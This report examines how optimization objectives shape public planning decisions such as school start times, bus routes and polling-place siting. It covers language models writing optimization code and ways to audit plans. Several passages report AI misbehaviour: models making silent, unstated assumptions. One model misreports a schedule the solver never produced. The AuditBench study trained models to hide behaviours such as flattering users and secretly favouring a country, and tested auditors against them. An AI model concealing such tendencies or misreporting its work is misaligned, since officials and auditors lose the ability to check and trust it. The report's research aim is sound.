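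Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a model to search for better school timetables. It combined several goals, including lower bus costs, into one objective, and the district could change how much each goal counted. In December 2017 the school committee unanimously approved a policy of later starts for older students and earlier finishes for younger ones. The district then published a timetable that changed the hours of more than 80% of its schools.

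The losers were mostly families with younger children. Some elementary schools would have started at about 7:15 a.m. and finished in the early afternoon, so parents would have had to change their working hours or pay for childcare. Critics said this would be hardest for people in low-paid jobs with fixed shifts. Parents noticed the problem as soon as they could look up their own school, and the superintendent withdrew the timetable before the end of the month.

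The district kept the old start times, but it had already used the team's software to redesign its bus routes. The researchers reported in 2019 that the new routes had removed 50 buses and saved about $5 million a year. Boston evidently accepted optimization when it saved money without changing when children went to school.

The designers had a good reply to the charge that they had ignored fairness. They had modelled equity, and their timetable would have shared the most convenient start times more evenly among racial groups than the existing one did. The existing timetable also had winners and losers, but it had grown out of decades of separate decisions, and nobody had needed to defend it as a whole. Wang and colleagues cite a similar criticism that ordinary bureaucratic rules seldom have precisely stated goals and often go untested.

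A fair comparison therefore has to judge the new plan against the old one rather than an ideal timetable. But families had built their lives around the old hours, so the change itself was a burden. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, use the economic term "externalities" for costs that an optimization imposes on people outside it. If 1,000 families each paid $20 a day for extra childcare over a 180-day school year, they would pay $3.6 million in total, none of which would appear in the district's bus budget.

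Boston's plan is best described as a defensible choice that lost politically, with little sign of bad data or a programming mistake. The committee's unanimous vote shows that people can agree on an objective without knowing what it will mean for them. Later high-school starts sounded like more sleep, but they also meant that other children would start at 7:15. If the district had published two or three complete timetables before the vote, families could have objected while the committee still had a choice.

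### Louisville's school buses

Jefferson County Public Schools, the district that includes Louisville, Kentucky, did not have enough bus drivers. Its public goal for the 2023 school year was to get every eligible child to school with the drivers it had. It hired the company AlphaRoute to redesign the bus routes, which fell from about 730 to about 600. The district also spread its schools across nine start times so that buses could make more trips.

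The practical objective was to cover the journeys with fewer buses and drivers. On the first day of school, August 9, many buses ran hours late, and the last children got home just before 10 p.m. Families without a car or a flexible job had the fewest alternatives. The failure was obvious without an investigation, and the district closed its schools for more than a week while staff revised the routes and drivers learned them.

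A schedule with few buses can fail badly when its time estimates are slightly wrong. Suppose a bus makes three afternoon trips in a row, and each takes 15 minutes longer than planned. The children on the first trip get home 15 minutes late. Those on the third wait an extra half hour for the bus and get home 45 minutes late. Real delays can be worse because young children may need help finding the right bus, and a driver on an unfamiliar route may miss a stop.

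An optimizer that minimises the number of buses will use up spare time between trips unless the planner protects it. A ten-minute gap may keep the third trip on schedule, but the objective doesn't count that benefit. The planner could set a minimum gap or add a penalty for likely delays, but either might require more drivers, which the district did not have.

Poor execution and unrealistic travel times explain the first day's problems better than a wrong objective does. The district was short of drivers, so using fewer was a reasonable aim. But it changed routes and start times everywhere at once, which left little chance to find mistakes before children were on the buses. Having drivers test the routes on the actual roads would probably have revealed more than running the software again.

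The district had tightened its routes in 2023 to avoid choosing whom to serve, but it still had to choose. In 2024 its board voted to end bus service for most students at magnet schools, which admit children from across the district. This harmed families who had chosen those schools because they offered a bus, but residents could see who would lose service and challenge the board members responsible.

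### A siting tool for vote centers

The University of Southern California's siting tool is a more typical example of an objective that can go unnoticed, because there has been no comparable public failure. The Center for Inclusive Democracy's *Voting Location Siting Tool*, a short guide for election officials and communities, says the tool is available in 14 states. The tool identifies half-mile-wide areas where a voting site would probably serve people best.

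The tool uses data on race and ethnicity, disability, poverty, voting by mail, turnout, the share of residents who are voting-age citizens, and the share of eligible people who are not registered. GreenInfo Network also includes commuting data in each map square's score.

The list of factors doesn't reveal the objective, because the result depends on the weights. This invented example uses only two factors, each scored from 0 to 1.

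| Area | Turnout | Eligible but unregistered | Total with weights of 50% and 50% | Total with weights of 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.55** | 0.48 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 | **0.52** |

With equal weights, area A gets the site. If the planner shifts ten percentage points of weight from turnout to registration, area B gets it. The first set of weights favours people who already vote, and the second favours people who may not. A description of the tool as using turnout and registration data would fit either set.

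A planner also has to decide whether a high value should raise or lower the score. If many people in an area vote by mail, they may have less need for a vote center but more need for a drop box. High turnout could mean that a site would be busy, or that residents already manage to vote without it.

The Center calls the tool "uniquely transparent" and says the public can readily understand it, which is partly true. Community groups can open the map, compare neighbourhoods and argue with the county's choices, which they could not do if the county kept the analysis to itself. GreenInfo Network says users can switch layers of demographic and voter data on and off, but displaying poverty on the map does not change how much it counts in the score.

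The Center's guide also says that counties can customise the model for local needs. Neither the guide nor GreenInfo Network's account gives the weights or says whether a county can change them itself, has to ask the developers, or can only adjust the map afterwards. A resident relying on these descriptions would know that the tool considers poverty, but not how much poverty it would take to outweigh low turnout.

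None of this suggests that the tool recommends bad sites or that its developers are hiding anything. They designed it to help counties reach underserved voters, and it may do that better than an official working from habit. Los Angeles County took the weights for its own mapping from a structured consultation, so people outside the technical team can help set them. Any county using the Center's tool could publish its weights beside the map, along with the sites that would change if the weights were slightly different.

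## What happens when a language model writes the optimization model?

A county that uses the Center for Inclusive Democracy's siting tool can at least ask the developers what weights it uses. A language model, a program that generates text and code from written requests, may generate new weights each time an official asks it to "place these polling places so that access is good", and the official may never look at the code that defines "good".

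### From a request to solver code

*Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides an optimization model into five parts: sets, parameters, variables, an objective and constraints. The sets list the towns and possible buildings, and the parameters are data about them, such as populations and distances. The variables are the planner's decisions, and the objective and constraints have their usual meanings.

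The language model writes all this as a program, usually in Python, which loads the data and calls a solver. Some systems stop there, while others let the model run the program, read any error message and try again. Luo and colleagues compared the two approaches on 2,634 problems from nine benchmarks, using Qwen models, which anyone can download. Letting a mid-sized model revise its programs raised its average accuracy from 46% to 65%. The best result, from a model three times as large, was 73%.

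Running the code exposes crashes and impossible constraints, but a program that minimises the wrong quantity runs without error. One of the systems that Luo and colleagues tested might help, because it writes out the five parts in words before any code, so an official could read the objective before the solver starts. They added this step to improve accuracy, but it did so for only some models.

Real requests also come with messy data. *NLData2Opt* (2026) tests whether models can work out the parameters from data tables, some of which contain irrelevant columns. Even the stronger models scored no higher than 0.77 for correctness. A county's spreadsheet could easily have one column for residents and another for past voters, and the model would have to pick one.

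### What the accuracy scores measure

Published accuracy varies widely with the type of problem. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, gives a best result of 97% on NL4Opt, a set of short textbook-style problems. The best result was 57% on IndustryOR, which uses industrial problems, and 31% on RetailOpt-190, where many constraints interact.

These figures probably understate what the best current models can do. Many of the tests used small or older models, and the survey reports that the share of answers containing errors ranges from 15% to 54% across these benchmarks, with the highest rate in IndustryOR. If half the answers in a benchmark are wrong, a perfect system will score about 50%.

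Even with better answer keys, a high benchmark score would show that a model can carry out an objective, but not whether it can choose a sensible one. As *ConstraintBench* (2026) describes, the main benchmarks run the model's code and compare the resulting objective value with a reference value. This requires a single correct number, so the problem normally has to state what to minimise. A benchmark could include the task of finding the site with the smallest average journey to the three towns, and the answer would be 3.2 km. It could not include the task of finding the site with "good access", because a model could defend km 0, km 4 or km 10.

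A plan can match the reference number and still differ from the reference plan, as *SAILOR* (2026) acknowledges about its own scoring. In the three-town example, a grader that checked only the number of people within 5 km could not tell km 0 from km 4. This problem seems small when the request is complete. For *OptiMind* (2025), experts checked 30 randomly chosen formulations whose values matched the reference, and all 30 were correct, though a sample that small could miss an error rate of several percent.

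### "Place these polling places so that access is good"

To turn this request into code, a model has to make at least the following choices.

| Choice | Possible answers | Where it appears in the code |
|---|---|---|
| How to combine journeys | Average, longest, worst-served group | The objective |
| What counts as a journey | Miles, minutes by car, minutes by bus | The distance table the program loads |
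| Who counts | Residents, registered voters, past voters | The column used as weights |
| Which groups to compare | None, race, income, car ownership | Extra variables and constraints |
| Which buildings qualify | All of them, or a filtered list | The set of sites, before the solver starts |
| How busy a site may be | No limit, or a cap on load | A constraint, or nowhere |
| Which of several tied plans to use | Any of them | Usually nowhere |

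Only the first choice is sure to show in the objective itself. Suppose the program contains this line:

`minimise sum(weight[i] * trip[i])`

The line would be the same whether "weight" held residents or past voters, and whether "trip" held miles or minutes. Each choice can change where the building should go. Suppose 10 of the 60 residents at km 0 voted last time, along with 20 of the 30 at km 4 and 5 of the 10 at km 20. The average journey for all residents is shortest if the building is at km 0, but the average for past voters is shortest if it is at km 4.

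Switching from kilometres to minutes can matter as much. Suppose traffic makes the 4 km between the first two towns take 20 minutes, while every other kilometre takes one minute. The worst-case objective still picks km 10 if the program uses kilometres, but it picks km 4 if the program uses minutes, because the longest trip to km 4 takes 20 minutes and the longest trip to km 10 takes 26.

An omitted constraint is harder to spot than a bad one. If the language model leaves out load, no line of code will refer to it, and the official will have to notice that it is missing.

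### Ask, assume openly or assume silently

A model that receives an incomplete request can ask a question, state an assumption or fill the gap without saying so. In *Ask Before You Optimize*, Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models do each. They took 100 complete optimization problems and hid about half of the facts about objectives, constraints and assumptions that a reader could not infer from the rest. In a delivery problem, for instance, the request might omit whether the courier has to return to the depot. A simulated user had the missing facts but revealed them only when the model asked.

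The best of the four models tested, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, uncovered every important missing fact in 58% of runs. The other three did so in 43% to 51%. The models also averaged between 0.4 and 0.7 silent assumptions per run, in which they treated an unconfirmed fact as settled without listing it as an open question.

Better instructions helped one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. When Ge and colleagues had it keep a running list of gaps and ask multiple-choice questions about them, its success rate rose from 51% to 68%. But the average number of questions also rose, from about two to ten, and a busy official might not answer that many. With open-ended questions, the same method raised success only from 47% to 54%, and the model stopped asking too early in 41% of runs.

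The study does not report separately how often models missed a hidden objective. Its simulated users also had a definite answer to every question about a hidden fact. A county official asked whether to minimize the average or the longest journey may have no answer, because the board has never discussed it. In that case the question is useful even if it delays the plan.

People may also discover what they want only when they see a proposal. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) tested this in *Let's Have a Conversation*, using a simplified version of a real San Francisco problem in which ten schools are assigned to three start times. They used a language model to play 436 principals, parents and officials, each with a hidden rule for scoring schedules. After a single exchange, the software found a schedule with the highest possible score for 17% of these simulated users. That share rose to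 26% when the users tried to explain everything at the start, and to 65% when they could hold a conversation.

One simulated principal could ask for a later start, see that this made too many schools start at once, and then ask for a compromise. An election official could similarly see that the plan with the shortest average journey leaves one town 20 km from its polling place. But each user in the experiment wanted a good start time for one school, along with acceptable results for the district. Software that learns to satisfy its user may produce a plan that suits the official but not the voters.

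### How language models divide scarce resources

When a request doesn't specify the objective, the language model's own tendencies may determine which one it writes. Researchers have studied these tendencies mostly by asking language models to choose between people, not to write optimization code.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, used data from homelessness services in St. Louis. They gave eight models ten pairs of households and asked which household in each pair should get transitional housing, a scarce long-term programme, while the other went to an emergency shelter. When given only the households' details, most models followed no consistent rule, favouring the household at greater risk of becoming homeless again in some pairs and the one at lower risk in others. When given only a prediction of that risk, every model followed a fairly consistent rule, and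 all but GPT-3.5 favoured the lower-risk household. Changing a model's input data can therefore change which households it favours, even if the instructions stay the same.

Pokharel and colleagues also had two small models compare households' questionnaire answers, and used the comparisons to rank hundreds of households by vulnerability. They did this twice for each model. The correlation between a model's two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order both times. The rankings had almost no relation to the official vulnerability scores, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22. The data was confidential, so they kept it off the cloud and could use only models that ran on their own computers. Larger and newer models might well be more consistent.

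Models can also agree with one another and still differ from the public. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce describe two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has damaged their health by smoking, drinking or taking drugs. In an earlier study, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the other patient. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. The models chose the other patient 9% of the time with reasoning and 25% without it. They usually preferred to choose at random.

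Rewording the random option as "flip a coin" did not change this preference. But models were much less willing to call the patient "at fault" for not getting the kidney than to call the patient "responsible". Llama 4 Scout was an exception to the main result and almost always gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit. Both rules have serious defenders, but a hospital that changed model suppliers could change rules without deciding to.

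In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), Han, Hosseini and colleagues gave language models the same questions about dividing pirate treasure that 150 people had answered. Each model gave the same answer as the matching person 55–67% of the time, and the larger reasoning models agreed with people no more often than small ones did. The models applied stricter standards than people did. They mostly approved of a share when its owner would not prefer anyone else's, while people were more willing to accept weaker guarantees.

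The wording also affected the models' reasoning. The three models whose reasoning the researchers examined tended to apply a standard of fairness when asked whether a share was "acceptable", but tended to consider their own gain when they could see everyone's share and were asked whether to swap. An official might likewise get different advice depending on whether they ask if a plan is "acceptable" or if it could be "better".

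*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) studies language models as planners that divide goods among others. In an example with two people and three goods, the first person values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| Aim | First person gets | Second person gets | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80 and 40 |
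| Best result for the worse-off person | Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 |
| Equal values | Good 3 | Good 1 | 35 and 35 |

The equal division throws away the second good, so both people do worse than under either of the other divisions. In a set of similar problems, people often chose to minimise inequality, but four models from 2024 rarely did when they worked out a division themselves. Two of them, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, consistently chose equal divisions when given a list of options. If the instructions did not ask for fairness, the models tended to maximise the total.

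If the same tendencies applied to polling places, a language model might use the average objective when asked for the "best" sites and a different one when asked for "fair" sites. This is plausible but uncertain, because dividing treasure or kidneys differs from writing a siting program, for which textbooks have standard models.

### A test for silent choices

No published study appears to have tested which objective a language model silently chooses when it places public facilities. Ge and colleagues come closest, but they used general operations research problems.

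The missing experiment would be simple. A researcher would give a model the same county data many times, changing only the request. The researcher might ask for "good access", "fair access", "convenient" sites or an "efficient" plan. A control request would state the average objective explicitly, to separate coding mistakes from choices about values. The researcher should choose data for which different objectives select different buildings.

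With 100 fresh conversations for each wording, the researcher could estimate, to within about ten percentage points, how often the model chose each objective. For every run, they would record whether the model asked a question, whether its reply named the objective, and what the code minimised. They would also need to trace the weights and distances back to the data. A choice would count as silent if it appeared in the code but not in the reply.

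The researcher could not tell from the map alone which objective the model had used. In the three-town example, km 4 could come from the group objective, the average journey of past voters or the longest trip in minutes. Some runs might have no objective in the code. Drossman and colleagues found that general-purpose chatbots often tried school schedules one by one instead of using a solver. In a run like that, the researcher would have to work out from the conversation how the model had compared the options.

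### Cheap alternatives and fluent explanations

A language model can make an arbitrary choice look like expert advice. It might write that a plan "ensures equitable access for all communities" when the code minimised the average journey and left ten people 20 km from their polling place. A human consultant could write the same sentence, but the county could call a meeting and ask what it meant. An official who gets a polished answer in a minute has less reason to suspect that the plan depends on a choice they could question.

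The same software can also make the choice much easier to see. An official could ask for the best plan under each of five objectives, with a map of each plan and a list of the neighbourhoods that gain or lose. Few planning offices could afford this when every change meant more work for a specialist. Drossman and colleagues ran 3,488 conversations for about $800, or 23 cents each, including the cost of simulating the users. With GPT-5, their software called the solver an average of 13 times per conversation. A model of a whole county would take longer to solve, but running it five times would usually cost far less than hiring a consultant.

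The benefit depends on someone asking for alternatives, or on the software offering them by default. The alternatives also need to differ in their assumptions. If all five plans use past voters as weights, the official will see five maps and still miss that choice. Asking the model to list its assumptions before it writes any code would help, though the results from Ge and colleagues suggest the list will often be incomplete.

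### Do the stated reasons match the code?

A language model's explanation of its code may include both what the code does and why the model chose that objective. A programmer can check only the first part by reading the code. For example, if the explanation is that the model "minimised the average journey because every resident counts equally", the programmer can confirm that the code minimises the average journey, but not that a belief about equality was the reason.

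A language model's descriptions of the optimization can also be wrong. In the San Francisco experiment, models that received the solver's raw output sometimes misread it and presented a schedule that the solver had not produced. In another conversation, the software offered to show what would happen if "some schools" had no start time, and the simulated principal agreed. The code then allowed one preschool, McCoppin, to go without a start time, in which case the program would also leave it out of the average change in start times. The solver could therefore make the schedule look less disruptive by not assigning McCoppin a time, and the principal had no practical way to notice.

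*OR-Space* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that includes 100 tasks on explaining optimization models. A language model receives the documents, data, code and solver output, then answers questions such as which constraint is causing a bottleneck. The scoring rewards answers that rely on this evidence and penalises invented claims. These tasks test whether the language model can accurately describe a finished optimization model, but not whether it gives its real reasons for choosing an objective.

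A model's written reasoning provides some evidence about those reasons. In the kidney study, Hosseini and colleagues examined cases where a model held the patient highly responsible but still chose at random. In most cases, the model acknowledged this responsibility in its reasoning, then set it aside in the name of fairness. The reasoning fits the decision, but the model generated both, so the match does not prove that one caused the other.

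A planner can test a model's stated reason by changing the facts behind it. Suppose the model's stated reason for ignoring the longest journey is that everyone at km 20 has a car. The planner can add to the request that nobody there has a car and run it again several times. If the objective never changes, the cars were probably not the reason.

Software designers can prevent some mismatches by limiting what the language model may change. The most successful system that Drossman and colleagues tested could only fix or forbid a school's start time, change the weights on two objectives, limit either objective, or remove a limit. Because it could not write its own code, it could not drop McCoppin from the schedule, and anyone could check its description against a short list of changes. But the researchers had chosen the two objectives, crowding and disruption, in advance, so a parent could not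 have added a third, such as equal disruption for rich and poor schools, by asking the language model.

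## Which audits can reveal what a plan was optimised for?

An auditor might be a state inspector, a court's expert or a residents' group. They can read the objective if they have the model's code. If they have only the data, they can work out what plans other objectives would have produced. With only a list of polling places, they must infer the objective from the result, and several objectives may fit.

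### Reading the code

The auditor starts with the line that states the objective and traces every name in it back to a data file, because the same line can count residents or past voters, and miles or minutes, depending on the file. The auditor then examines the constraints. Some describe physical or financial limits, such as the size of a room. Others are what Laufer and colleagues call "values-driven", meaning they guarantee some ethical or social standard, such as a 30-minute limit on waiting.

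Auditors need to examine the list of candidate buildings as closely as the objective. In Horton and colleagues' runs for early voting in Gwinnett County, Georgia, excluding churches and fire stations worsened the Kolm-Pollak equivalent by 58 m with 12 sites and by 495 m with 30. The best 22 sites from the full list scored better than the best 30 from the shorter list, so by this measure excluding those buildings was worse for residents than opening eight fewer sites. Both sets of runs used the same objective, so an auditor who read only the objective would have missed the difference.

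The auditor should also check how close the solver came to the best plan. If the program uses a fast approximate method, the auditor needs to know its guarantee. Laufer and colleagues warn that people who do not report this may unknowingly end up far from the best plan. In *Measuring and mitigating voting access disparities*, the method for the group objective guarantees only that the expected score is within four times the best possible, and this holds only if any voter's home can become a polling place. Actual results are usually much better than such guarantees, but the plan may still not be the best one under the stated objective.

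Exact solvers also stop once they have proved that a plan is close enough to the best. Horton and colleagues kept their solver's default tolerance of 0.01%, or about 10 cm on a journey of one kilometre. Suppose the three-town county sets the tolerance at 5% to save time, and weights the average journey at 0.8 and the longest at 0.2. Km 4 has the best score, 6.40, but the solver may stop at km 0, which scores 6.56, only 2.5% worse.

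Finally, the auditor should run the code. If it returns km 0 and the county opened km 4, the county may have used a different version of the code, or somebody may have changed the plan afterwards. The board might have had a good reason to change it, but the published objective would no longer explain the choice.

### Rerunning the data under other objectives

An auditor who has the data but not the code can build a new model, solve it under several objectives and measure how far the actual plan falls short on each. This table shows the results for the three towns. The percentages show how much longer each journey is than the shortest one possible with any of the three sites.

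| Site | Average journey | Longest journey | Worse-off group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| km 0 | **Best** | +100% | +100% |
| km 4 | +25% | +60% | **Best** |
| km 10 | +175% | **Best** | +150% |

If a plan is the best on one measure and far from the best on the others, the county probably optimised for that measure or something close to it. But an auditor who tries 20 objectives is likely to find one that fits by chance. Publishing all the results, as with a portfolio of plans, lets readers judge how selective the auditor has been.

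Reruns can also show whether poor access comes from a shortage of suitable buildings. In *Measuring and mitigating voting access disparities*, the plan that used only schools, libraries and existing sites cut white Floridians' average journey by 0.35 miles. Allowing a polling place at any voter's home would have cut it by 0.49 miles. For Black Floridians, the cuts were 0.27 and 0.35 miles. So about three-quarters of the possible improvement required only a different choice of public buildings.

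Florida could not have achieved all of that improvement, because the rerun ignored precinct boundaries and state law requires people to vote at their precinct's polling place. An auditor who compares a county's plan with an unlawful one will make the county look worse than it is.

Missing records can also distort a rerun. The same study's mapping software failed to locate about 15% of the polling places in each state. In North Carolina, it located the polling places of 78% of white voters but only 71% of American Indian voters, who had the longest average journey of any group. If the missing sites are mostly rural ones with unusual addresses, the true average for American Indian voters could be even longer.

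Some objectives produce results too similar to tell apart. In Horton and colleagues' supermarket tests, plans that gave the longest walk at least half the weight had almost the same longest walk as plans that ignored the average walk. An auditor could not tell from the longest walk alone whether a city had given the average half the weight or none.

### Reporting everyone's journeys and waits

With a list of open sites and either census data or voter rolls, an auditor can calculate how far people in each group travel. The auditor should publish the spread of distances within each group as well as the average. In North Carolina, Black voters lived an average of 1.32 miles from their polling place, and white voters 1.69 miles. Black voters made up 21% of all voters but 14% of the tenth who lived farthest away. Within that tenth, however, their median distance was slightly longer than white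 voters', at 4.38 miles compared with 4.31. Black voters also made up 23% of the tenth of voters with the most crowded sites.

Waiting times need the same treatment, because an average of ten minutes could mean that everyone waits ten minutes, or that one voter in ten waits 100 minutes and the rest don't wait at all. The auditor will need records from each site, preferably by hour.

These reports show who is badly served but rarely why. A long average journey for one group could result from an objective that didn't account for the group, from deliberate neglect, or from where its members live.

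### Comparing the plan with many others

Researchers who study gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour a party, face a similar problem. A party may win a larger share of seats than of votes because of how officials drew the map or because of where its supporters live. To separate these causes, researchers generate a large collection of alternative plans, called an ensemble, and see where the real plan falls within it.

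*A Comparison of Metrics for the Identification of Partisan Gerrymandering* (2021) describes a two-step test. A program first draws at least 1,000 maps that a state could lawfully adopt, usually with connected districts whose populations differ by no more than a few per cent. The researcher then picks a measure, such as the number of seats a party would win, and checks whether the real map is an outlier compared with the drawn maps.

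The simplest way to generate the maps is to start with one, move a small area from one district into its neighbour, and repeat many thousands of times. *Gerrymandering metrics* (2018) shows the results of one such run, which produced 19,184 plans for the 99 seats of Wisconsin's State Assembly. *Recombination* (2019), by DeFord, Duchin and Solomon, introduced a method that makes larger changes at each step.

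*Free Elections in the Free State* (2025) used an ensemble to study New Hampshire, and concluded that officials may have drawn the State Senate and Executive Council maps with partisan interests in mind. The result depended partly on which past election's votes were used. One enacted map was on the Republican-leaning edge of the ensemble with votes from close elections, but fell in the middle or leaned Democratic with votes from elections that one party won easily. The close elections matter more because a small advantage in them can decide who governs.

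For polling places, the alternative plans should cost about the same as the real one. If a county has 30 sites, a program could repeatedly close one and open another. Most of these plans would be poor, so any sensible plan would look unusual among them. A better test would keep only the plans that do about as well as the real one on the county's stated objective. Suppose 1,000 plans have an average journey within 1% of the real plan's, and 990 of them give group Y a shorter journey than the real plan does. Then the aim of a short average journey does not explain why group Y fared so badly.

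Whether Tarrant County's closures look unusual depends on which plans they are compared with. By Tackett's count, the most heavily Black and Hispanic zip codes lost 49 of their 73 Election Day sites. If the county had dropped 92 of its 316 sites at random, those zip codes would have lost about 21, and a loss as large as 49 would almost never happen. But counties don't close polling places at random. Tarrant tended to close sites that were near others, so a fair ensemble would consist of plans that did the same. Those plans would probably close more sites in dense neighbourhoods than random closures would, so the loss of 49 might look less extreme.

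*Complexity and Geometry of Sampling Connected Graph Partitions* (2019) warns that it is easy to fabricate a set of alternatives that makes any chosen plan look like an outlier, which an auditor could exploit. To trust comparisons with such sets, a court would need to know that two sets could not both survive hostile experts' scrutiny and yet pick out different plans as extreme. The paper treats this as a hypothesis that researchers still have to test, although some courts had already relied on evidence from these comparisons.

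An ensemble can also make a bad outcome look normal. If one party has 60% of the vote in every district that anyone could draw, it will win every seat under every plan, and each plan will look typical. Similarly, if all the buildings on a county's list are in the north, every plan will serve the south badly, so the auditor would find nothing unusual about the county's plan and might never ask who made the list.

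What an audit reveals also depends on the measure it uses. *Don't Trust A Single Gerrymandering Metric* (2024) points out that an unusual number of seats is easy to interpret, while an unusual value on a more abstract measure is not. The choice of measure also matters for polling places, as Florida's competing measures of distance show. Auditors can guard against this by announcing their measure before they see the results, or by reporting several.

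*Recombination* concludes that goals left out of the ensemble's rules probably better explain a plan that is a clear outlier, but comparing the plan with the ensemble does not identify those goals.

### Working backwards from a decision

Inverse optimization tries to identify the goals behind a plan. According to *Inverse Optimization*, a review of the field by Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), it starts with a decision and finds the objectives that would make that decision the best, or nearly the best. Ordinary optimization does the reverse, finding the best decision for a given objective.

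Suppose an auditor believes that the three-town county minimised the p-centdian, written here as

w × average journey + (1 − w) × longest journey

but does not know w, the weight on the average. The auditor can write each site's score in terms of w and find the values for which that site wins.

| Site | Score | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| km 0 | 20 − 16.8w | w is at least 0.83 |
| km 4 | 16 − 12w | w is between 0.56 and 0.83 |
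| km 10 | 10 − 1.2w | w is at most 0.56 |

If the county chose km 4 using this kind of objective, it gave the average between 56% and 83% of the weight. But the choice alone can't show which objective the county used, because the group objective would also lead to km 4, as would the average journey of past voters.

Later decisions can narrow the possibilities. The county might lose the building at km 4 and have to choose between the other two, or it might find the money for a second site.

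| Later decision | Weighted score, with w between 0.56 and 0.83 | Group objective | Parity objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Km 4 closes | km 0 if w is above 0.64, km 10 if it is below | km 0 | km 10 |
| The county opens two sites | km 0 and km 10 | km 4 and either other site | km 4 and km 10 |

The county's choice of two sites is more informative than its choice of one. If it opens km 0 and km 10, it was not using the group or parity objective, because group Y would travel 5.5 km on average and group X would not travel at all. This would not prove that the county used the weighted score, because the Kolm-Pollak equivalent would pick the same pair at every level of inequality aversion at which it would pick km 4 as the single site. If the county opens km 0 and km 4, only the group objective in this table fits.

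This reasoning assumes that the county used the same objective both times, which might not be true after an election. It also assumes that all three buildings were available. If the one at km 0 had not been, the county would have had to open those at km 4 and km 10 whatever its objective.

Real decisions rarely fit any objective exactly. Chan and colleagues explain that researchers therefore often look for the objective that best fits many decisions, and accept some error. They also have to rule out useless answers, such as an objective that gives everything zero weight and so makes every plan equally good. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 excludes that objective.

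Combining decisions by people with different priorities can cause the same problem. *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (2018) gives an example in which some decision makers favour one goal and others favour another. If a researcher treats all their decisions as imperfect attempts at a single goal, the method produces a compromise that none of them chose, and that compromise is optimal only under an objective that gives zero weight to everything. An auditor who pooled 20 years of decisions by rival county boards could have this problem.

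The method has worked best where planners cooperate. Chan and colleagues describe a widely used system that recommends routes to logging-truck drivers in Sweden. Its developers collected routes that drivers preferred and worked backwards to the weights on fuel costs, road quality, speed limits and safety. *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (2026) describes a similar study of an industrial company. The researchers listed the goals that might matter with help from an expert planner, inferred the weights from past production plans, and then interviewed an expert planner about the results. An auditor could do the same with election staff, who might point out a goal the auditor had not considered.

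### What a Mexican welfare programme valued

*What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) provides a detailed public example. It studies PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households about $20 a month. The programme ranked households by a poverty score, and indigenous households ranked higher than similar non-indigenous households. Either the programme gave their welfare more weight, or they gained more from the money.

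To find out which, the researchers first estimated how much each type of household gained from the programme. They could do this because it had started in 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and in 186 others in 2000. They then searched for the weights that best explained the ranking of 7,767 households, given the estimated effects on consumption, child health and school attendance.

Indigenous households gained so much more than others that the ranking implied a weight about 16% lower for them (95% range 4% to 20% lower). Looking only at who ranked highest would have suggested a higher weight. The ranking also implied greater weight on poorer, larger and less educated households, which broadly matched the preferences of 429 Mexican residents the researchers surveyed in 2023.

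The implied weights describe the ranking's effects and may not match anyone's intentions. The programme's designers built the score to predict which households had low incomes, using facts such as occupation and housing materials. They did not need to decide how much an indigenous household's gain should count. Even officials who did choose such weights might have been wrong about who would benefit.

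An auditor can also attribute a preference to the wrong characteristic. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of a policy that favours one race. If the auditor leaves race out of the analysis, the policy may appear to favour an income level that is common among that race. The full method also needs a characteristic that affects how much people gain but that the policy does not value in itself. Björkegren and colleagues argue that a household's mix of males and females is one. Without such a characteristic, the auditor has to assume either the weights on people or the weights on outcomes, and can infer only the other.

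The same ambiguity would arise with polling places. A county that opens extra sites in a poor neighbourhood may value access for residents there more highly, or may expect each site to add more votes there. An auditor would need to know how much a site raises turnout in each neighbourhood to distinguish between these explanations. Few counties have anything like PROGRESA's randomised rollout, and published estimates of the effect of distance vary too much to use instead.

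### Testing what a language model tends to choose

If a language model writes a siting program, an auditor can read the objective in the code, as in any other program. The code shows what one plan optimised, but not what the model would write for the next county. That depends on tendencies the model learned in training, which aren't written in the code. An auditor has to find them by giving the model many requests and examining what it does.

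Such tests can miss much when a model conceals its tendencies. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to disclose it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write varied passages for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings were less effective than that tool.

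The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The best tool succeeded in 87% of runs on one set of models, but it helped little with models that had learned from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger auditor might do better.

A county's auditor has an easier task, because the auditor already knows which objectives to look for and has no particular reason to think that a commercial model conceals how it chooses polling places. Running the experiment on silent choices with the county's own data should reveal any strong tendency to favour one of those objectives. The auditor would have to repeat the test if the supplier updated the model before the next election. To audit an existing plan, the auditor needs the code, data and solver settings from the run that produced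 it, so the county has to save them when it makes the plan.

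## Which laws and public procedures make officials state and defend an objective?

A county has little reason to save its code and data for an auditor unless a law requires it. From 1965 to 2013, federal law went further in parts of the United States, requiring officials to show, before they moved a polling place, that the move would not leave minority voters worse off. No federal law has replaced that duty, and most new rules on AI don't cover decisions about where to put a public service.

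### Federal review before 2013

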